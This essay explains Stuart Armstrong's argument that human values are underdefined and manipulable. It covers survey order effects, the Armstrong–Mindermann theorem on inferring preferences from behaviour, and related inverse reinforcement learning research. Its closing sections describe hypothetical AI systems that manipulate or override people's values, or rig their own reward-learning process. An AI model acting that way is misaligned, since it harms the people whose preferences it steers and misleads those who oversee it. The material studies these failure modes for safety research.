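# Stuart Armstrong's thesis that human values are underdefined and manipulable

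## What does Armstrong claim about human values?

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that aims to have AI systems infer what people want, instead of having programmers write it down. Nobody has written a complete description of what people care about, and a powerful system working from an incomplete one may sacrifice whatever it leaves out. A system that learned values from people themselves might avoid that problem.

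Values (or preferences, which mean the same thing here) rank some states of the world or courses of action above others. A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour, such as using a driver's choices to infer how they weigh speed against safety.

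Stuart Armstrong thinks people often don't have the values that work of this kind usually assumes they have. Such work treats finding out what those values are as the hard part. Armstrong, a mathematician who later co-founded the company Aligned AI, was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when he published a short post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, in November 2017. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI alignment took place. He argued that people have no settled values on many questions, that the values they do have shift, and that a capable agent could manipulate them. Somebody therefore has to choose how to fill the gaps, and Armstrong points out that this choice is itself a value judgement. In March 2018 he clarified his terms in *Defining the ways human values are messy*.

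### Four kinds of mess

The 2018 post uses four adjectives to describe human values. They are contradictory when people hold firm opinions that conflict, as when someone loves food and badly wants to be thin. They are underdefined (Armstrong also writes "underdetermined") when people have no strong opinion and their answer depends on how someone phrases the question. His examples include abortion and press freedom, where a person's view may depend on which moral category the issue brings to mind.

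Values are changeable because they shift with social pressure, new roles in life or new information, and Armstrong suspects that people don't notice most of these shifts in themselves. In the 2017 post, he says that his own left-wing opinions had come to agree on most important issues with the libertarian opinions of his colleague Anders Sandberg, though neither man had changed his political label. Values are manipulable because capable humans, and potentially advanced AI, can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push people's values in a chosen direction. Another of his 2017 examples is a politician who moves a large part of the electorate with one pronouncement.

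The adjectives overlap. A person with two weak, conflicting preferences has an underdefined value. If both preferences grow strong, the value becomes contradictory, but there is no clear point at which this happens. Manipulable values are also changeable, because manipulating a value means steering how it changes.

Underdefined values are a problem for engineers partly because a reward function puts every outcome on a single scale, so that any two outcomes can be compared. Armstrong notes that human preferences need not do this. A person may have no view on how two outcomes compare, and a system that needs a number for each will have to get the numbers from some other source.

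The gaps also grow as the world changes. Few people today care whether Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus of France failed in their feudal duties to each other, and people of that period gave little thought to the law of medical negligence. Armstrong infers that our positions on future disputes are even less settled than our positions on present ones. Our eventual views will depend on contingent facts, such as which events happen first and who argues for what, so an agent powerful enough to control those facts can control the resulting values. Armstrong began working on the subject when he realised that this includes an AI built to serve those values.

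### The reporters survey

Armstrong's main evidence is an old opinion poll. Interviewers asked Americans whether reporters from communist countries should be free to work in the United States, and whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union. The percentages in favour depended heavily on which question came first.

| Order of the questions | Communist reporters in the US | American reporters in the USSR |
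|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters first | 36% | 66% |
| American reporters first | 73% | 90% |

The experiment dates from 1948, and Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published it in 1950. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) give the lowest figure as 37 percent in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. In Armstrong's reading, a few respondents had firm views on press freedom or on national security, but most had a soft attachment to both, and the first question prompted one line of thought more strongly than the other. Political scientists have reached a similar view from different evidence. Zaller and Feldman (1992) write that opinion research normally treats a survey as a passive reading of attitudes people already have. They find this hard to reconcile with the evidence, since the same person often gives different answers to the same question in different interviews.

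Different people answered in each order, so the poll does not show anyone changing their mind. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least 37 people in every 100 would have answered the question about communist reporters differently in the other order. That minimum is large, but it falls short of Armstrong's "most".

Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig proposed a competing explanation in 1983, that the second question reminds people of a norm of even-handedness: if our reporters may go there, theirs should be able to come here. On this account, respondents have a settled value, fairness between rivals, but don't think of it until the second question reminds them.

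Stark and colleagues tested the idea with another of Schuman and Ludwig's examples, a pair of questions about whether labor unions and businesses should be free to spend money on elections. In a 1947 poll, support for union spending fell from 23 to 16 percent when that question came second, and support for business spending rose from 13 to 24 percent. If fairness is the cause, the effect should appear only where people already favour one side, since otherwise they have no favouritism to correct. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States, where question order still moved both answers by five or six points, and in nine other countries. The effect appeared in five of the six other countries where people rated unions and businesses differently, and in none of the four samples where people rated them alike.

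Later results from the reporter questions are evidence for the same explanation. Schuman and Stanley Presser asked the questions again in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Tom W. Smith of the National Opinion Research Center split the later respondents by their answer about communist reporters. Asking about the communists first lowered support for American reporters from 40 percent to about 22 percent among people who would keep the communists out. People who would let the communists in almost all said yes to the Americans in either order. We would expect this if people were trying to be even-handed, because only someone who has just refused one side has a refusal to be consistent with. The comparison is a little rough because the order of the questions also affects who ends up in each group. But Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order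 Effects*, found the same pattern with compulsory national service. When the question about young men came first, 43 percent strongly favoured service for them, compared with 33 percent when the question about women came first. The drop was largely or wholly among people who opposed it for women.

So Schuman and Ludwig are probably right about the mechanism, but this weakens Armstrong's claim less than one might expect. A norm of even-handedness requires treating both sets of reporters alike, but leaves open whether to admit both or neither. It raised support for the communists in one question order and lowered support for the Americans in the other. If hearing both questions had simply reminded people of what they already valued, the answers they gave second should show their considered views, with 73 percent in favour of communist reporters and only 66 percent in favour of American ones.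 That is hard to believe of the United States in 1948. More likely, the respondents had a settled view about fairness, but many had no settled view about how open the press should be.

The poll does not show whether those people had weak opinions or strong ones in conflict, so it does not separate underdefined values from contradictory ones. Smith has some evidence about weak opinions. In one survey, asking first about feeling alienated from society reduced people's confidence in major companies. The drop was largest in the middle of the scale, among people who had agreed with three of the six statements. The share of them with a great deal of confidence fell from 33 to 10 percent. Smith had expected the largest drop among the most alienated. He suggests that many people in the middle group had no fixed attitude and had answered more or less at random, which would make them easier to sway.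 He looked for evidence of this but found little. The middle group contained more non-voters on a similar set of questions about public spending, but not on alienation. In 1982 he called the explanation plausible but unproven, which still seems fair.

Changing the order of survey questions also leaves much of the pattern in people's answers intact. When Stark and colleagues compared countries on support for business spending, the pattern was nearly the same whichever question came first (a correlation of 0.97). Even if individual answers shift, something fairly stable makes one country more permissive than another.

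### Anchoring

Experiments on prices provide a second line of evidence. In 2003 the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described asking students whether they would buy various goods for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asking for the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered more, but the same students would still offer more for the better of two bottles of wine. Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that people know roughly how goods compare, but a meaningless number can set how much they will pay overall. Similarly, people in the reporters survey had a much clearer view of how the two cases should relate than of what the answer in both should be.

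The evidence for this finding is weaker than its fame suggests. Anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later judgement, is very well supported for factual estimates. For preferences, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results as inconsistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects in the journal *Management Science*, reports an average difference between high and low anchors of 0.83 standard deviations, which is large and remains so after a correction for unpublished failures. However, the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. The social security experiment used an arbitrary number and real purchases, the conditions under which the evidence is weakest, so it would be unwise to rest much of the case for underdefined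 values on it.

### Learning values or defining them

If a person would have said yes in one order and no in the other, Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer gives their real value. He explains why in a slightly earlier post, *Learning values, or defining them?*, by comparing two puzzles unrelated to ethics.

The first is Bertrand Russell's teapot. Nobody has looked closely enough to know whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and even a complete search a century from now could not rule out one that had since fallen into the sun. We still feel that the question has an answer, because a probe sent to any particular spot would have shown whether a teapot was there.

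The other puzzle is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Diego Maradona broke the rules by scoring Argentina's first goal with his hand, but the referee allowed it and Argentina went through. We already know all the relevant facts, so a superintelligent AI could not tell us more. The answer depends on whether "winning" means getting the official result or getting it within the rules. Armstrong uses the example again in the 2017 post, where one reader objected that the answer is straightforward and anyone can look it up. Anyone can look up the official result, but giving it as the answer means choosing the first definition.

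Something is unidentifiable when the available evidence does not settle it, and indeterminate when there is no fact to find. The teapot is at worst unidentifiable, but the winner of the match, in the sense that people argue about, is indeterminate. In these posts Armstrong claims that many human values are indeterminate too. This differs from his 2018 theorem with Sören Mindermann, which is about how little behaviour alone reveals.

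Researchers often present their work as though values were like the teapot. In Armstrong's notation, they assume that a person has a true reward function R and offer a procedure P for estimating it. He thinks that in most cases they have only given a procedure and called its output the person's values. When P gives an odd result, someone who believes in R will try to make P more accurate, while someone who doesn't will ask whether P is a good definition of human values and what might go wrong if we adopted it. In the football match example, this would mean noticing that a definition based on the official result lets a team win by cheating when the referee is not looking, and asking whether that is acceptable for the purpose at hand. Armstrong says that treating R as non-existent helped him find some of the faults in value learning algorithms.

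A smaller example is whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values. Armstrong responds by asking, "do you want it to?" Where drunk and sober values differ, somebody has to decide how much the drunk ones count, and will probably be sober when deciding. A commenter brought up a legend that the ancient Sumerians considered every major decision both drunk and sober, and acted only if they agreed with it in both states. (Herodotus tells a similar story about the Persians.) That rule is reasonable, but adopting it is still a choice about how much drunk values count.

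### The case for discovery

These claims conflict with the way people ordinarily talk. People say that they thought they wanted a certain career but found it dull, or that an ambition turned out to be their parents' rather than their own. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell treat such remarks as expressing beliefs about values, which the speaker has revised in light of evidence. They conclude that people have something like a map of their own values and correct it as they go. They suggest that the evidence is the brain's reward signal, roughly the pleasure or disgust that an experience produces.

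In their worked example, a diner tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae, and the diner feels disgusted and lowers the estimate of how good they are. Someone else says that they are very healthy, and the diner raises the estimate without any new sensation, because the diner already values health. Later the diner reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would have occurred whatever the diner's values were, so it is poor evidence about them, and the diner partly restores the earlier estimate. Statisticians call this last step explaining away, and people reason about ordinary facts in the same way.

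Wentworth and Lorell claim that a person's values are a structure inside the mind, and that stated preferences are only a proxy for it. If they are right, an unstable survey answer might be a poor measurement of a stable value, which would weaken the argument from surveys.

This account of how people think is attractive, but it doesn't quite establish that the values exist. Wentworth and Lorell themselves mention that a confused reasoner can have beliefs about something that does not exist, such as the whereabouts of a dog that nobody owns. Someone could carefully revise their beliefs about their values even if, on some questions, they had no values for those beliefs to describe. The escamoles example also depends on the diner distinguishing disgust at insects from "actual values". A diner who considered the disgust a value would reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, and it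 is not obvious what further experience would show which diner was right.

Moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, have a different reason to expect that a true R exists. Armstrong replies that even if they are right, nobody has yet defined it satisfactorily, and it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined. This is advice about method and does not refute realism. A realist could answer that people built better and better thermometers long before anyone could say what temperature was. But they could do so because different thermometers largely agreed, so the realist would need to show that different ways of working out what is good agree to a similar degree.

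Armstrong uses the example of philosophers to question the view that a person's true values are the ones they would endorse after long and well-informed reflection. Philosophers often agree that two widely accepted premises lead to a controversial conclusion. One then accepts the conclusion while another rejects it and gives up a premise, and logic does not settle which to do. Armstrong thinks the choice depends a good deal on accident, although he allows that reflection weeds out the least coherent ideas. He would rather study how philosophers change their minds than assume they would all reach the same view. He gives no data for his account, and defenders of idealised reflection have none about where it would end. Those defenders can still fairly object that working philosophers have neither unlimited time nor full information.

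Commenting on the 2018 post, zulupineapple objected that much of the apparent mess comes from people being bad at predicting and evaluating consequences. Someone who could live for a while with each of two choices, the commenter argued, would have a much firmer preference between them and be harder to talk out of it. Zulupineapple also said that what Armstrong calls changeable is often just a sensible response to circumstances. Armstrong answered only this last point, saying that he meant people changing their values themselves, through experience or social pressure. Zulupineapple replied that this can be reasonable too, as when someone who valued food over weight becomes ill from overeating and reverses the order.

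The objection seems right for choices like that one, and it probably explains many of the cases that look underdefined. It is less convincing when living with a choice changes the person judging it. Someone who spent ten years in a religious order and ten years out of it might end up with a firm preference, but which preference might depend on the order of the two periods. Armstrong made a related observation in 2017. He said that a view people hold more or less by accident can become part of their identity once somebody attacks it, even though they would have defended the opposite view in a slightly different world.

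## Can a person's values be read off from what they do?

If people give unstable answers when asked about their values, we could instead watch what they do. Economists have long treated choices as evidence of preferences, and inverse reinforcement learning rests on the same idea. Both approaches need an assumption about how desires lead to actions. Someone who pays for a gym and never goes may want to exercise but lack willpower, or may only want to feel like a person who exercises.

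Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much we can learn about a person's values from their behaviour when we don't know in advance how rational they are. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person has a reward function R, with rewards between −1 and 1. A planner p turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including the person's reasoning, forgetfulness and biases. The observer sees π and has to infer p and R from it.

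To make this task as easy as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows how the environment works and knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More data could not help, because the observer can already predict every action.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because a planner could ignore R and always produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further assumption.

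Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which leaves the same actions best. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The new ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the observer sees, because the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

The ambiguity matters if an AI system has to act for the person. The system's regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems with corrupted reward signals. The bound implies that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible.

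The half comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. Take the reward function with the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies, and suppose the AI's policy falls short of the best by x. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the AI now falls short by D − x. The two shortfalls add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more, and the person's behaviour rules out neither reward function.

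### Why simplicity does not help

Many problems of inference seem unsolvable without a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. No amount of data can rule out the theory that gravity will stop next Tuesday, but we can reject it as needlessly complicated. One might hope to reject a planner that ignores its reward function for the same reason.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit the person's behaviour exactly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants.

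| Pair | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every action scores zero | Follows π whatever the rewards are |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do whatever they in fact do: that action scores 1 and all others 0 | Greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid whatever they in fact do: that action scores −1 and all others 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

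A minus sign in front of a planner means the planner reverses the rewards before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R). In the last row the two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged. The person never makes a mistake on the first two accounts. On the last one every action is a mistake, so an AI that accepted it would try to stop people from doing whatever they were about to do.

These degenerate pairs are also about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces π, so the shortest description of π can't be much longer than the shortest description of such a pair. Each degenerate pair can be described with π and a few extra lines of code, such as a loop that finds the largest number in a list, so its description is at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair that fits.

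How much "slightly" means here depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct account of a person and every other account needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which the conversions they use add at most a small constant c to a program's length. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

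The same reasoning applies to the sensible pair (p, R), the one people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wants and failings. Reversing both signs gives (−p, −R), which predicts the same behaviour and takes only a little more code. Someone who wants friends and good health but sometimes acts against those wants can therefore also be described as wanting loneliness and illness and being very bad at getting them. This may be the most troubling result in the paper, because the two accounts are opposite on everything the person wants.

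Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove, for reasonable languages, that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). They only conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. A sensible account would have to describe how strong each bias is in each situation, including why anchoring seems to affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and settle disputed questions about rationality. Philosophers and economists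 have also long looked for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the solution is to add normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and they cannot come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough for an AI to work out the rest from data.

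### What does Alice want?

An appendix to the paper illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can end the hand by calling or folding, and she calls.

Alice may call because she wants Bob's money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. She would then have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens, and would be calling in order to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under either one.

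Suppose we could read the program Alice is running. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. We could tell which she is by reading her program, but not from the call alone.

This depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest. A programmer who writes "P_win" tells us that the number is a probability of winning, but neurons have no labels. Before reading Alice's preferences from her brain, we would have to decide which patterns of activity stand for cards, for Bob or for winning. In practice we would watch what she does when she already knows Bob's hand, and that would probably be enough to decide. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other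 people's behaviour.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the proofs but challenged the conjecture. He argued that human behaviour is complicated, so any program that produces it will be long, and the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce it. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for the human policy π might compute it from the true planner p and reward R. Each degenerate pair would then contain the true pair inside its copy of π and be slightly longer.

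Kokotajlo also thought that the argument proved too much, because similar reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. One could instead start with an empty void and add a "law" that lists everything that happens afterwards, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both alternatives are easy to construct from the history, just as the degenerate pairs are easy to construct from π.

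Armstrong replied that the sensible pair carries extra information, because it lets us calculate how far each of the person's choices falls short of what they want. For the degenerate pairs, this calculation is trivial. He compared the pairs to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the other into the same picture and a second, complicated one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture can be worked out from the first. Kokotajlo answered that this exception is what they disagree about, because if the shortest way to produce the behaviour uses the true pair, the information about mistakes comes with it. Armstrong granted this was possible, but took the failure to find any simple method as evidence against it.

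The conjecture therefore remains open. The comparison with physics is less damaging to Armstrong's thesis. Armstrong pointed out that physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish their work, while someone learning a person's values would know the whole policy and still have to divide it into wants and mistakes. Kokotajlo objected that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions to say what would have happened if things had started differently. This is true, but it hardly matters which of two physical theories we use if they differ only by a pair of cancelling minus signs, because they make the same predictions, whereas an AI told to maximize the reward function R would have the opposite goal from one told to maximize −R.

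Even if Kokotajlo is right that the true pair is the simplest, it is only slightly simpler than its negative. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its program. If the negative were three bits longer and these were the only two candidates, there would still be a one-in-nine chance that the person wants the reverse of what they seem to want. Using a different reasonable programming language might change the gap or even reverse it.

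Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor would not be enough. He expected the best theory of the brain to have many components, with no obvious division between planner and reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on.

### Preference as a stance

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that having a certain preference is an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes an "intentional stance" in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and use that to predict its behaviour. We do this with chess programs as readily as with people. Armstrong's preference stance is instead meant to find out what someone wants so that we can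 satisfy it, and he thinks the best interpretation for prediction need not be the best one for this.

People find it hard to see the difference because they interpret one another by instinct. Armstrong calls this instinct an empathy machine, and it makes some explanations feel simpler than they are. "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of lightning, although a full description of an angry god would be far more complicated than the theory of electromagnetism. Armstrong says an AI without our instincts could predict everything we do and conclude that we are fully rational, and "it would not be wrong."

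The post replies to Veedrac, a reader who argued that the existence of many mathematical models of a person's preferences does not make the preferences subjective. Veedrac compared this to temperature, which we can put on any numerical scale, even one where hotter things get lower numbers, without changing which things are hotter. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denied this would be wrong about the facts. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, but that it is enough for us to find them in ourselves.

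Veedrac seems to have the stronger argument about the theorem. The theorem is about what an observer can conclude from a policy, and a suffering person differs from a happy one in more than their policy. In their own poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann allow that facts about someone's inner workings can help settle what that person wants. Armstrong can still say that somebody has to interpret those facts, but he would need a separate argument for this, because the theorem does not rule out that one interpretation is correct.

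### What assumptions can buy

Researchers infer preferences from behaviour, often usefully, by making assumptions about the person. Rawat and Rust (2026) review such work in economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest published application they know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

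Assuming that people are rational is not enough to identify their values from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that the reward for an action can always be set to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. This fits the behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, much like the greedy pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. One remedy is to assume that the reward for one particular action is known in every state. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but may fail when circumstances change. Another remedy is to observe the same agent in two environments that work differently enough, which determines a rational agent's rewards up to a constant.

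*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer reward functions from people's behaviour without assuming that anyone behaves optimally. The method gives each person a declared limit on how far short of the best they fall, and keeps only the reward functions consistent with every limit. Adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If their behaviour is varied enough, the set can come close to the rewards that would make an ideal policy optimal, even when nobody in the data behaves nearly that well. A reward function that values everything equally always remains in the set, because any behaviour is optimal under it, so the method needs extra rules to exclude it. Each limit is also a normative assumption expressed as a number, because we can't judge how badly someone is doing without some idea of what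 they are trying to do.

The more we assume about the planner, the more we can infer about the reward function. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what they like. If we assume only that their average loss shrinks towards zero over time, we can learn which option they like best but not how they rank the others. A diner who always orders the same dish may dislike the rest of the menu or be indifferent to all of it. If we instead assume that people choose better options more often, according to a fixed formula, and judge the options more accurately with experience, we can estimate how much they value each option from how often they choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can also bound the error in that estimate.

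An agent's beliefs, like its values, can be hard to infer from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system is competent and chooses optimally, and that the observer can see how much utility it obtains. In the paper's example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments. Everything it has done so far fits two different models of the disease, so an observer can't tell which one it uses, but the models recommend opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure another drug has altered.

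### Do language models escape the theorem?

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Language models may pick up these assumptions because they learn from a lot of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's behaviour.

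Several recent systems use language models to help infer people's preferences from their actions. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party and has to infer Alice's tastes from where she has eaten. A language model lists actions Alice might take and estimates how likely each would be if she had a given preference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the language model supplies the planner. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, and uses a language model's common sense to decide which features of a demonstration matter.

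Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires assumptions that go beyond a short list of biases. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found experimentally that a model of how people infer one another's goals and costs had to represent the relationship between the people involved. Nobody has written down all the conventions that such judgements depend on, but using a language model may make this unnecessary.

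Strictly speaking, this does not escape the theorem. The observer in the theorem already knows the person's whole policy, which includes everything they would say or write. A system could predict every human judgement about motives and mistakes without treating any of those judgements as correct. Armstrong made this point when a reader suggested that remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising" should count as evidence. Making a remark is also behaviour, and we need an assumption to treat the remark as honest and accurate.

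Language models make the assumption much easier to adopt. A designer can tell a system to interpret people roughly as people interpret one another, and leave the details to what the model has learned. This is close to what Armstrong asked for when he said an AI would need our empathy machine to divide behaviour into preferences and mistakes as we do. But the designer has still chosen to trust human interpretations, and somebody has to decide whose interpretation to use when people disagree.

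### Unidentifiable or indeterminate?

The theorem shows that values can't be identified from behaviour alone, but every person could still have a complete and definite set of values. If each brain contained a full reward function written in a code that nobody could read, all the proofs would still hold. Both versions of Alice have definite desires, but we can't tell from the call which version is playing.

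Armstrong's thesis that many values are underdefined therefore needs other support. The paper comes closest to giving it in a section on how human judgements of rationality vary. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The paper also notes that question order affects what people say about their own values.

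Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any account of someone's wants and mistakes also reflects the culture, personality and history of whoever produced it, and even how the issue was presented to them. They conclude that we can't simply ask people to assess their own rationality, because they might have answered differently if their lives had gone another way.

They use this variation to argue that a sensible account is complex, but an account can be complex even if the values themselves are determinate. People disagree about many questions that have a definite answer, and some of Slovic and Tversky's participants may have been wrong and then corrected themselves. Inferring indeterminacy from disagreement would require showing that nothing makes one answer better than the others. For the participants who changed their minds, this means showing that no fact settles whether the argument corrected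 a mistake or led them into one.

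## What follows if an AI can change the values it is learning?

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only watches. A working AI system would also talk to people, advise them and change their surroundings while learning their values, so it could affect those values.

Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* presents this danger of steering as one half of a dilemma. The other half is that if the AI must disregard anything that depends on contingent facts, it has nothing left to learn on many questions, and an agent built to maximise human values could not determine what to do.

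Only the second half of the dilemma depends on values being underdefined. If everyone already had a complete set of values, an AI could aim at those and ignore any later changes. The danger that an AI will steer people's values exists either way, because it may be able to change even a firm, definite value.

### Overriding a person's preferences

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper explains why an AI might steer people even while trying to serve them. A mild example is a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. Stronger methods would include propaganda, drugs and coercive brain surgery. Afterwards, the AI has at least two explanations that fit everything the person does. The person may now want something new and be pursuing it rationally, or they may still want what they wanted before and be acting against it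 because of what the AI did.

Suppose the AI gives the first explanation a small probability ε. The expected value of overriding the person is then

ε × (value by the new preferences) + (1 − ε) × (value by the old preferences).

In an invented example, leaving the person alone is worth 10. Overriding them is worth 1,000 if the new preferences are genuine, which has a probability of 0.01, and 9 if they are not. The expected value of overriding is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91, so the AI overrides the person despite being 99 percent sure that this makes things worse for them. With these numbers, it would do so at any probability above about one in a thousand.

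The AI also chooses what the new preferences will be, so it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for the small chance that God exists. A designer could set ε to zero, but that would mean deciding in advance that no preference an AI causes can be genuine, even one that comes from good teaching.

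If the person is not fully rational, the AI has a reason to take over even when it is certain what they want, because it could pursue their goals better than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour is far from optimal by their own reward function. They acknowledge that this definition has no natural zero point. An AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them, and nothing in the model represents mental integrity or self-determination.

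### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Its main example is a child deciding whether to value a career as a banker or as a doctor. The child asks one parent and permanently adopts the answer. Success is easier in banking, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the child believes the parents will say.

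If the parents always agree, and the child thinks the two answers equally likely, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is then uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends only on facts about the world that the child does not control.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable, because the child cannot shift the expected result, but the child can still influence the process. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that the right career is banking or medicine depending on which parent it asks, and no fact about that world can make both conclusions correct.

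If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask. The child will get more reward by asking the mother.

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

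A riggable learner may also sacrifice reward under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

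Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened under some default behaviour. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope during the next hour can write that function itself. If the agent is told instead to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one.

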